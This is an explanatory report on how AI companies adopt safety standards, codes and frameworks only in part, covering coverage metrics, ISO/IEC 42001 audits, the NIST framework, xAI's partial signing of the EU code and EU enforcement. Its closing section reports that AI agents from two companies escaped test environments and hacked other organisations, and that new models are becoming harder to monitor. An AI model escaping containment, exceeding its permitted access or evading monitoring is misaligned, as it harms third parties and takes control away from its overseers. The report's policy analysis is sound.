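# Partial adoption of AI safety standards and the gaps it leaves

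## What partial adoption is and how it can be measured

Partial adoption means adopting some of the applicable requirements of a standard, code or framework but not others. In AI safety, the companies concerned build general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions across many fields. The requirements include testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, guarding it against theft and reporting accidents to the authorities. A requirement applies if it is relevant to what a company does, whether or not the company has adopted it. A rule on wireless networks, for example, doesn't apply to a company with no wireless equipment. But a company that trains a powerful model leaves a gap if it skips the rule on theft, no matter how many other rules it follows.

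Regulators, customers and the public see a certificate, a signature or a policy document, but seldom the gap that partial adoption leaves. To measure that gap, they need to know which requirements the company left out and how much of the risk those requirements address. They can identify the omissions if they have a full list of the requirements that applied. Judging the risk is much harder because it requires a way to compare how much each requirement matters.

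### Standards, codes, commitments and frameworks

The documents that companies adopt in part differ mainly in who writes them. A standard, in the formal sense, is a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules or guidelines for repeated use, according to *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a glossary by the Croatian national standards body, HZN. The best-known international bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. Their joint committee for information technology sends drafts to national standards bodies for a vote, and ISO/IEC (1994) required 75% of the votes cast for publication. No single company can pass or block a standard under that procedure. Government agencies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also write standards.

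A code of practice, usually written by a regulator or a group of experts it has convened, spells out how to meet a broader duty, often a legal one. The main example in AI is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The EU's AI Act puts obligations on companies whose models pose systemic risks, and a company can show that it complies by signing the code (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's obligations. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted more than two dozen signatories in December 2025.

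A voluntary commitment is a public promise, usually short, that companies make alone or work out with a government. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. The newest American example is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which six companies signed with the White House in September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls.

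It may be hard to tell a standard from a promise. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test models before deployment. The idea came from an essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who modeled the body on the US financial industry's self-regulator.

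A company safety framework is a policy that an AI company writes and publishes on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its own most capable models. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's the Responsible Scaling Policy. Twelve companies had published one when Stelling and her co-authors, most of them at the research group SaferAI, compared them. Most frameworks are built around what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use.

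Because the company writes its own framework, it can also revise it whenever it likes. *Published company policies*, a page kept by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Frequent revision may well be healthy in a field that moves this fast, but an outsider checking a company against its own framework has to determine which version to use.

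### Five ways to adopt in part

Companies can take up part of any of these documents in at least five ways.

1. Narrow the scope, so that the rules cover one product or only released models. Samsung's framework deals with AI that runs on a device, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.
2. Drop requirements. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, excludes radiological and nuclear risks from its framework, along with AI that replicates itself.
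3. Soften the wording. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, committed itself with the word "would" in February 2025 and with "may" in August.
4. Postpone. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 had a place for safety levels from the fourth upward but did not yet define them.
5. Do the work but publish only some of it. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, and it released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

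Some cases are hard to place under a single heading. The Grok 4 example belongs under the fifth only if xAI ran the tests, and without a model card, outsiders can't tell whether it did. xAI's August revision removed one commitment and weakened another. The February text had committed the company to having external testers attack its safeguards, but Stelling and colleagues found no such commitment in the August text. The revision also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately to "we may notify".

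Softening is the easiest of the five to miss because every heading can stay the same. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and described the speed-up as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" relative to 2020–2024. The next version kept the threshold but compared the speed-up with "historical rates" and gave no figure. Someone using a checklist would mark the threshold as present in both versions. But an outsider could have shown that a model had passed the old threshold, and would have trouble doing so for the new one.

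Postponement is hard to measure because a late requirement looks the same as an abandoned one until the company delivers or gives up. The September accord set no dates for its four commitments. In December the six signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Six of the companies that signed in Seoul, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had still not published a framework when METR compiled its list.

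### Tailoring and cherry-picking

Leaving out a requirement is often appropriate. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* gives some of the clearest rules on when to do so. It sets starting lists of security controls (safeguards such as access limits or audit logs) for US federal computer systems. Agencies then adjust the list to suit each system, which NIST calls tailoring.

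Two grounds for leaving out a control matter most here. The control may not apply, as with rules for wireless equipment on a system that has none, or another measure may do the same job. For example, a small organisation may not have enough staff for separation of duties, the principle that no one person should control a sensitive process from end to end. It can audit more often or screen its staff more strictly instead. NIST calls the replacement a compensating control.

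Cherry-picking means leaving out a requirement that does apply because meeting it would be costly or embarrassing. Replacing a control because of its cost is not always cherry-picking, though. NIST lets an agency replace a control that is too expensive for what it achieves, provided the substitute gives equivalent or comparable protection. The agency must explain why it could not use the original control, then assess and accept the risk of the replacement. Agencies must also account for every control on the starting list, record a reason for each one they remove and get responsible officials to approve the result. They cannot remove controls that the law requires. ISO's comparable document is the statement of applicability, which lists the controls an organisation uses and explains why it excludes the rest.

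Without the paperwork, tailoring and cherry-picking look the same from outside, because in both cases a requirement is missing. The facts that would distinguish them are internal to the company, such as how the system works, which substitute is in use and what managers said about the cost. A company that has cherry-picked also has an incentive to describe its choice as tailoring.

Most company safety frameworks barely explain why they exclude certain risks. When Stelling and colleagues rated these explanations, only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10%. Cohere did give a substantive reason, writing that studies of how likely the excluded abilities are to arise and cause harm are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". This reason matches neither of the two grounds above, because thin evidence about a risk does not show that the risk is absent,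 and Cohere names no other measure that would deal with it. A better defence may well exist, but it would have to rest on facts about Cohere's own models. Cohere is not among the five developers that Stelling and colleagues treat as leading in capability, and its models may be nowhere near self-replication.

Revisions are ambiguous in the same way. A company that loosens a commitment may have learned that the original was badly designed, or it may want to be held to less. Stelling and colleagues found that outsiders cannot easily tell which without a log of changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic published its reasons at length when it removed its promise to pause unilaterally from version 3 of its policy in February 2026, so readers can judge those reasons for themselves. Not every company has been so open. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments,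 study finds* (2026) reported on an outside review that found leading AI companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols.

Outsiders can also underestimate adoption, because a company may do more than it publishes, out of caution about liability or lack of interest in paperwork. IBM, for example, has summarised its existing AI governance practices but has not published a framework for severe risks. Its practices might cover much of what a framework would contain, or very little, so the absence of a framework is weak evidence either way.

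### Coverage and risk-weighted coverage

The simplest measure of partial adoption is coverage, the share of applicable requirements that a company meets, each counted equally:

C = requirements met ÷ requirements applicable

Risk-weighted coverage is the same share with each requirement counted by how much risk it deals with. Give every applicable requirement a weight, larger for those that deal with more risk, and then:

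R = sum of the weights of the requirements met ÷ sum of all the weights

Suppose ten requirements apply to a company. Nine are minor, with a weight of 1 each, and one is serious, with a weight of 11, so the weights add up to 20. A company that meets the nine minor requirements and skips the serious one has C = 9/10, or 90%, and R = 9/20, or 45%. It can truthfully advertise that it meets nine requirements in ten while more than half of the risk goes unaddressed. Other choices give other pairs of numbers:

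| What the company does | C | R |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the nine minor requirements only | 90% | 45% |
| Meets the serious requirement only | 10% | 55% |
| Meets the serious requirement and four minor ones | 50% | 75% |
| Meets the nine minor ones and persuades the regulator that the serious one does not apply | 100% | 100% |

The last row shows how much tailoring can change the score. A requirement that does not apply is left out of the top and bottom of both fractions, so the company's score goes from poor to perfect without any change in its conduct. Whoever decides which requirements apply therefore has a great deal of control over the result, and neither formula can detect a false claim that a requirement is irrelevant.

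For company frameworks, even the list of commitments to measure against is open to dispute, because the companies did not work from a common text. Their frameworks share some elements, such as plans for oversight and for updating the policy. But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also records large differences, such as xAI and Magic relying heavily on numerical benchmarks when most of the others do not. If each company is measured against its own framework, one that promised little can score very well.

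Both formulas treat a requirement as either met or not met, but a softened promise is somewhere in between. One remedy is partial credit. Stelling and colleagues score each item from 0% to 100% and give "may consider" less credit than "will". If the company in the example adopts the serious requirement in loose wording that earns half credit, C rises to 95% and R to 72.5%, though whether such wording deserves half credit is a matter of opinion. Stelling and colleagues also score only what a framework commits the company to, so a company could score well by promising an outside audit and then hiring an auditor with too little expertise to find anything.

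The hardest part is choosing the weights, because the same conduct can receive very different scores depending on them. The weight of 11 for the serious requirement in the example is an assumption. If we call that weight w, the company that skips the requirement scores R = 9/(9 + w). The score is 90% if w is 1, the same as plain coverage, but it falls to 75% if w is 3 and to 9% if w is 91.

Stelling and colleagues weighted 65 criteria by their own judgement of how much each matters for managing risk, and gave equal weight to four broad areas, from identifying risks to governance. They published the weights and their reasoning, so a reader who disagrees can redo the calculation with different weights. However, the weights are not based on any measured amount of harm.

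Assigning fixed weights also assumes that requirements work separately, and often they do not. NIST notes that protection usually comes from a set of controls that reinforce one another. If two safeguards against misuse of a model each stop 90% of harmful requests, independently of each other, then 1% get through when both are running, 10% when only one is, and all of them when neither is. Removing one safeguard raises the share that gets through by 9 percentage points, and removing the other as well raises it by another 90, even though the two are equally effective. No fixed pair of weights can describe both omissions correctly. NIST instead judges the group of controls by whether it still achieves its purpose, such as secure remote login, and considers for each missing control whether the group can achieve that purpose without it.

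In principle, a requirement's weight should be based on an estimate of how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and how much the requirement reduces it. AI companies publish little of the information needed for this estimate. Stelling and colleagues examined twelve frameworks and found that none gave probability or severity scores for the risks it identified. Bengio and colleagues found that such frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power.

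## ISO and NIST standards that allow parts to be left out

ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework are general standards for managing the risks of AI, and both are designed to let an organisation leave parts out. An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 has to write down which controls it excluded and why. If it wants a certificate, an outside auditor examines those reasons. Organisations that use the NIST framework don't have to record what they left out or have an auditor examine their reasons.

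ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its AI work rather than how a particular model behaves. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a company has to decide who is responsible for its AI, work out the risks, keep a record of its decisions, track how its systems perform and deal with any problems. A certificate confirms that the company has such a process, but it does not guarantee, to take one of CEPA's examples, that nobody can misuse Anthropic's Claude.

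### Clauses, scope and controls

The standard consists of numbered clauses and an annex of controls. Schellman, which certified Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business AWS, explains that clauses 1 to 3 are background and clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements. A certified organisation can't skip any of those requirements, such as assessing the impact of its AI systems (clause 8.4). A companion standard for auditors, ISO/IEC 42006, requires the certifier to confirm that the client "addresses all requirements". The clauses of ISO/IEC 42006 appear in NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist that India's accreditation board uses to vet certifiers.

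However, the clauses apply only within a scope that the organisation sets for itself, which can be the whole company or a single product. Schellman finds that organisations generally limit the scope to customer-facing systems, because customers are usually the ones who ask for the certificate, though organisations are free to include more. The certification AWS announced in November 2024 covered four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. A year later AWS reported a follow-up audit with no findings, but that result applies only to the services in scope.

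Within the scope, the organisation assesses its risks (clause 6.1.2), decides how to treat them (clause 6.1.3) and then turns to the controls in Annex A. SureCloud's *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls*, a guide by a compliance vendor, counts 38 controls in nine groups. They cover areas such as data governance, transparency, bias and human oversight, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*.

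An organisation doesn't have to use all 38 controls, but it must explain in its statement of applicability why it included or excluded each one. According to SureCloud, auditors read this document closely and record a finding against the company if an exclusion lacks a credible reason.

Suppose a company excludes 8 of the 38 controls and meets the other 30. Its coverage is 30/30, or 100%, because the excluded controls count as not applicable. If 3 of the 8 do apply, the true figure is 30/33, or about 91%. Anyone can redo this calculation from the statement, which lists each exclusion with a reason. A narrowed scope is harder to spot because the statement is a list of controls, with no line where a company would explain leaving its research division out of scope.

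One good reason to allow this much freedom is that the standard has to work for any organisation that provides or uses AI. In SureCloud's example, a control that is critical for a financial firm whose models make credit decisions can be irrelevant to a team that uses AI only to search its own documents. A single compulsory list would either give the search team needless paperwork or leave out controls the financial firm needs. Fixed lists also go out of date. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company that relies on ISO standards, told CEPA that rigid regimes "struggle to keep pace" with the technology. Synthesia has an obvious interest in that view, but anyone who writes a fixed list does have to guess which risks will matter in a few years.

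ISO's kind of tailoring is also more disciplined than the tailoring in most AI developers' own safety frameworks, where Stelling and her co-authors found hardly any reasons for excluding a risk. An auditor can dispute a reason that is written down and dated.

### What the auditor checks

The certification audit has two stages. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes stage 1 as a review of documents, including the scope, the policies, the methods for assessing risk and impact, and the statement of applicability. This typically takes a day or two. In stage 2, which Schellman estimates lasts about one to three weeks, auditors interview staff, observe processes and collect evidence that the company does what its documents describe. They work from a sample and must say so in their report. The certificate is valid for three years, with a smaller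 audit in each of the first two.

ISO/IEC 42006, which came out in 2025, adds rules for the auditors themselves. As reproduced by NABCB, they include the following:

- Each auditor needs at least four years of work experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI systems, and 24 hours of training.
- The team as a whole must know every control in Annex A.
- The certifier may not advise its clients on AI management or recommend specific solutions to them.
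- The certifier must ensure that the scope includes "all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system".
- The audit must establish that the client has identified the controls that its risk assessment makes necessary.

The rule on significant risks is the best protection against a scope chosen to avoid problems, because it gives an auditor grounds to reject that scope. But the clause includes no test for significance, and the auditor starts from the client's own risk assessment. A company that rates a risk as negligible will conclude that the risk needs few controls. An auditor with a year's experience of AI would have to be quite confident to overrule a leading developer on what its own model can do.

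The people leading audits may also be new to AI audits. For up to two years after 2025, a team leader may count three audits of information security systems in place of three AI audits. This is probably unavoidable with a new standard, since someone has to lead the early audits.

A client can also withhold evidence. Before the audit, the certifier asks which information the client will not show, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. If the certifier decides it can't do an adequate audit without this information, the audit has to wait until the client grants access. If the audit goes ahead without it, the certificate does not have to record what the client withheld.

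If a client persistently or seriously fails the requirements for one part of its certificate's scope, the certifier must remove that part, and the certificate remains valid for the rest. This is fair to the parts of the company that comply, but the reduced scope may be the only public trace of the failure. A regulator would therefore benefit from keeping old certificates and comparing them with new ones.

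### What the public sees

A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for Automation Anywhere, a Californian maker of automation software, is an example of the information an outsider receives. The scope covers all AI-based automation products that the company delivers to customers, including its own models and the third-party language models it accesses through Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The certificate names one location, the San Jose head office. Development and security teams are in scope, while senior management, legal and human resources are "restricted inclusions". The certificate refers to version 1.2 of the statement of applicability, dated 4 June 2025, and states that it does not certify any product.

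An outsider can learn a fair amount from this. For instance, the scope covers products delivered to customers and does not mention AI that the company uses only in-house. But the certificate does not list excluded controls, so it would look the same whether Automation Anywhere had left out none of the 38 controls or 15 of them.

Companies could publish more, and some do. SAP has a public web page for its statement of applicability. Microsoft makes the certificate and the audit report for Microsoft 365 Copilot available on its Service Trust Portal. By contrast, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives the date 21 October 2025 and a general description of the standard, but no scope or statement of applicability. Anthropic keeps the certificate in its online Trust Center.

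Under the accreditation rules, a certifier must tell outsiders who ask the name, standard, scope and location of any client it has certified, except in exceptional cases, such as for security reasons. It needs the client's written consent to share the statement of applicability, unless the law requires disclosure. A regulator with the power to demand documents can ask for the version of the statement cited on the certificate and the one before it, and compare them to see which exclusions are new. Customers and researchers can see the statement only if the company agrees.

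### Whether the audit reaches severe model risks

Among developers of the most capable models, Google is relatively clear about what its certification covers. According to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, the certificate covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. This description doesn't include Google's other products or the training and pre-release testing of new Gemini models, though the certificate's detailed wording might include the training and testing.

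Google Cloud also writes that these products "are certified". This is imprecise, because certifiers are supposed to stop clients from implying that a certificate applies to a product. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* states more precisely that the certification covers the company's "AI management process over a specified scope of services".

The scope of Anthropic's certification is less clear. Anthropic (2025) announced the certification that January as independent validation that it had "a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks". The announcement does not name any products. On a help page, Anthropic lists the certification among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its programming interface for developers, and sends users of consumer products to a different page.

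Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers catastrophic risks, such as AI helping someone make biological weapons. In the August 2025 edition of its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2025) says the ISO certification validates its "risk frameworks", but does not say whether the auditors looked at that policy.

The auditors may have examined the risk that Claude could help someone make a biological weapon. If Claude is in scope, this is surely a significant risk relevant to the system, and it should appear in the risk assessment. One aim of stage 2 is to confirm that a client follows its own policies, so an auditor could also check whether Anthropic ran the tests it promised in its scaling policy.

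Such an audit may still not go very deep. Google Cloud notes that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", so no particular test for dangerous abilities is compulsory. ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to know about risk assessment, data quality, bias and information security, but not about weapons or losing control of a model. A team with that background could confirm that Anthropic had a procedure for judging its test results and had followed it, but would struggle to tell whether the judgement was right. A certifier may bring in technical experts, which would help a lot, but the certificate would look the same. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is therefore very weak evidence about severe risks unless the company also publishes the scope and the relevant parts of the risk assessment.

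### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's framework is voluntary. It divides AI risk management into four functions: Govern (set policies and responsibilities), Map (work out the context and the risks), Measure (test and track the risks) and Manage (act on them). Each function has categories and subcategories, and each subcategory is an outcome to achieve.

Under subcategory Govern 1.3, for example, an organisation has processes to determine how much risk management it needs "based on the organization's risk tolerance". A company that tolerates a lot of risk could achieve this outcome while doing rather little. That is reasonable when the company bears most of the loss, but much less so when a model might help someone make a weapon, because the people who would be harmed had no say in how much risk to tolerate.

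An organisation adapts the framework to its own needs by writing profiles. Its current profile describes the outcomes it achieves now, and its target profile describes the outcomes it wants to achieve. Comparing the two gives a gap analysis, which is useful for planning but is a poor measure of coverage because the organisation chooses the target. If 40 subcategories are relevant to an organisation, and it puts 20 of them in its target profile and achieves 18 of those, it has reached 90% of its target but 45% of the relevant subcategories. It could also close the remaining gap by removing the two unachieved subcategories from its target.

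The NIST framework has no minimum set of subcategories, and organisations do not have to publish a profile or explain what they leave out. They also cannot lose a certificate for leaving parts out. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Lessons Learned* notes that the framework "lacks internationally accepted certification", and in August 2026 CEPA found no official certification comparable to ISO's. A company that has adopted a handful of subcategories can truthfully say it uses the framework.

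Outsiders can learn a little more from NIST's crosswalk, which matches its subcategories to clauses in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. Govern 1.3 corresponds to clauses 6.1.1 to 6.1.3, on assessing and treating risk. Govern 1.5, on monitoring and periodic review, corresponds to clauses 8.2 to 8.4. If a company holds an ISO certificate, an auditor has examined something close to these outcomes, at least within the certificate's scope. The crosswalk matches topics but not rigour. Under Govern 1.5, an organisation decides for itself how often to review its risk management, while a certified organisation also has an outside auditor visit every year. An ISO certificate is therefore some evidence that a company follows the NIST framework, but a NIST profile is not much evidence that it conforms to the ISO standard.

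### Informed by, aligned with, conforms to, certified to

Companies describe their relation to a standard in phrases that sound alike and commit them to very different things.

| Wording | What the company claims | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Informed by | Its staff considered the standard when they designed their own approach | Hardly any; a citation or a meeting note would do |
| Aligned with | Its approach resembles the standard, possibly with gaps | A gap analysis that lists the differences |
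| Conforms to | It meets every applicable requirement | A list of what applies, reasons for exclusions, and records for each requirement |
| Certified to | An outside body has audited it and agrees | A valid certificate with its scope and the version of the statement of applicability |

Only the last of these phrases is subject to outside enforcement, because certifiers must act against clients who misuse their certificates. To check the others, a reader has to ask the company for evidence.

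OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and EU rules, contains three of the four. OpenAI describes its approach to the most severe risks as "informed by" standards that include ISO 42001 and the NIST framework. It describes its security programme as "aligned with" ISO 27001, the main standard for information security, and with three related standards on cloud security and privacy, ISO 27017, 27018 and 27701. It also lists "ISO 27001 certification" among the ways it validates its security controls.

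"Informed by" is a very weak claim. It would still be true if OpenAI had read all 38 controls in Annex A and rejected every one. OpenAI does not claim more than this, and readers who know the usual meaning of the phrase won't be misled, but someone skimming for the names of standards might be.

The phrase "aligned with" covers two standards against which auditors have assessed most of OpenAI's enterprise products, ISO 27001 and ISO 27701, and two for which OpenAI's table of audit coverage has no column, ISO 27017 and ISO 27018. The table, *Product compliance status* (2026), dates from July and includes eight enterprise products. Six are in scope for ISO 27001, ISO 27701 and SOC 2 Type 2 (an American audit of security controls over a period of time), and the other two are in scope for two of the three.

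Even a certification needs a stated scope. OpenAI cites its ISO 27001 certificate in a list of protections for its frontier models, next to measures for guarding model weights (the files that contain a trained model) before release. But the table showing what is in scope lists products for sale, so a reader can't tell from it whether the certificate covers the systems on which OpenAI stores unreleased weights, which are what a thief would most want. A blank cell in the table means "not in scope or not applicable", which combines the two explanations that a regulator would most need to separate.

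Secondhand reports of certification need checking as well. In August 2026, CEPA named OpenAI among the holders of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but OpenAI's table of 28 July has no column for that standard. OpenAI may have obtained the certificate after that date or left an existing one out of the table, or CEPA may be mistaken. The way to settle this is to look for the certificate. Google Cloud, for instance, directs customers to a public database where they can find its certificate.

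The choice of words has legal consequences where a state rewards companies for adopting a standard. Texas, for example, has a defence tied to substantial compliance with NIST's framework. Because the framework has no minimum, it doesn't define how much compliance is substantial, and unless a statute defines the word, a court will have to. The court might count subcategories or ask whether the company had dealt with the risk that led to the harm. The two methods could give very different answers for a company that met many minor requirements and skipped a serious one. Lawmakers could narrow the gap by borrowing from ISO and requiring a company that wants the defence to produce a dated list of what it left out and why. The company would lose the defence if the harm came from something it had wrongly listed as inapplicable.

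## xAI and the one chapter it signed of the EU code

In 2025, xAI signed one chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and refused the other two, which the code allows. The European Commission publishes the list of signatories, so anyone can see which chapters xAI left out. It is much harder to tell how much those chapters mattered, but one way to check is to look at a scandal that broke in December 2025, when people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children.

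### The three chapters and their signatories

Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Two of its chapters are for every developer of general-purpose models. The Transparency chapter provides a form for documenting a model, and the Copyright chapter helps a developer write the copyright policy that the AI Act requires, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists technical specifications, use cases and datasets as part of the documentation.

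The Safety and Security chapter is only for developers of the most advanced models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses such systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) operations. The chapter's lead drafters said in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these obligations.

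A company that signs this chapter promises to write a safety framework and follow it. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the company must identify a model's systemic risks, analyse each one, decide whether the risks are acceptable and add safeguards if they are not. It must complete this process at least once before releasing the model, and run lighter tests during development.

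The chapter also requires companies to explain revisions to their frameworks. Each new version needs a date, a version number and a changelog with reasons, and the company must give the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, unredacted access within five business days. xAI softened its own framework in August 2025, the month after it announced that it would sign, and the AI Office would learn why from a proper changelog.

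Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, quotes xAI's explanation, posted on X. The company said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach. Neither objection is a ground for tailoring, because xAI did not argue that the two chapters it did not sign were irrelevant to its models, or name another measure that would serve the same purpose. The Act still requires xAI to document its models and have a copyright policy, though xAI can try to show compliance in its own way.

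Meta refused to sign any of the code, saying it created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that go far beyond the Act. The Commission's September 2026 list of signatories has 21 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, but not Meta. According to a separate note, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 signatories besides xAI. By September it had removed eight of them, including Accexible and Lawise, and added one, AI Studio Delta. The list doesn't give reasons for the removals, which may have been withdrawals or corrections. It also doesn't show which of the smaller companies signed the safety chapter. That chapter is optional for developers without a systemic-risk model, so there is no gap when one of them doesn't sign it.

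### What a partial signer gives up

A company that opts out of a chapter cannot use the code to show that it complies with that part of the Act. In its guidance on signing, the European Commission says that companies outside the code must show compliance by "other adequate means" and report their measures to the AI Office. They should also explain how those measures satisfy the law, for instance with a gap analysis against the code. They may receive more requests for information and access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they do.

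This gap analysis would be more informative than one under NIST's framework, where an organisation chooses its own target. xAI would be measured against the code, so it could not improve its result by choosing an easier target. But the Commission offers the gap analysis only as an example, and xAI would submit it to the AI Office without having to publish it. An author who wants to know how xAI handles copyright learns from the list only that the company did not sign the copyright chapter.

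xAI, now called SpaceXAI, announced that it would add an invisible watermark to text from its Grok models from 7 November 2026 and cited the AI Act as the reason, according to IT之家's *xAI为Grok生成的文本添加隐形水印，响应欧盟AI法案* (2026). Administrators at its business customers can turn the watermark off. The Act's duty to mark AI-generated content is separate from the code's Transparency chapter, so the watermark is not evidence either way about whether xAI has documented its models.

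The Commission is fairly lenient with signatories. If they don't carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office will not necessarily consider them to have broken the code. It will treat them as acting in good faith and help them comply. The Commission gives the example of cybersecurity measures, which take time to put in place. A signatory may also withdraw at any time.

Suppose two companies have equally weak copyright policies. The first has signed all three chapters and is still working on its policy, while the second has signed only the safety chapter. The AI Office would offer the first company help and ask the second to justify itself. This makes sense if the first company is improving, but signing the code doesn't prove that it is. The Commission justified its patience by noting that the code had only just come out, which was a much better reason in August 2025 than at the end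 of 2026. It did not set an end date for this patience.

Opting out therefore seems to have little downside. xAI keeps the benefits of the chapter it signed, and it may not face the extra requests.

### Partial use of harmonised standards

The AI Act has a stricter rule on partial adoption for some high-risk systems. The rule involves harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the Commission lists in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, a company that follows one of these standards gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it complies unless they have evidence that it doesn't.

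The presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers the legal requirement. If a standard covers data quality and record-keeping but not human oversight, a company that follows all of it must still prove separately that it meets the oversight requirement. A company that follows only the part on data quality gets the presumption only for data quality.

Under Article 43(1), providers of certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions, may assess their own systems if they have applied the harmonised standards in full. If they have applied only part of a standard, they must use a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved.

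Leaving out a trivial clause has the same result under this rule as leaving out the most important one, so no one has to judge how much risk the missing part dealt with. That would be hard to defend if the result were a fine, but an outside assessment is a reasonable response to uncertainty, and the assessor can then look at what is missing. The rule is also narrow, since providers of most other listed high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, assess themselves whether or not they follow a standard in full.

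These rules are not yet in force. Massa, Grech and Scicluna note that the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, postponed key requirements until December 2027. The listed high-risk uses, which include biometrics and recruitment, have a date of 2 December 2027. EY gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery.

### Enforcement since August 2026

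The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its main powers, as listed in Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), are to demand documentation under Article 91, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

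Article 91 is the most useful of these powers for finding omissions because it does not depend on what a company signed. The AI Office can ask xAI for its copyright policy just as it can ask Google. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one and then fine the company for failing to answer.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* infers from them that the AI Office expects companies to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety obligations.

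Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

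The September list has only 22 names, including xAI, so at least nine of the companies that received copyright questions were not on it. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and it isn't clear whether xAI was one of them. She made clear that the Commission had selected companies for what they had failed to do. Such failures are a better guide to risk than whether a company had signed, since a signatory can also neglect its training-data summary.

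The best-known requests so far went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the whole code, after their AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations in the summer of 2026. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November the Commission asked for more information, including the number of incidents and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

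By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to unnamed Bloomberg sources cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission itself said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

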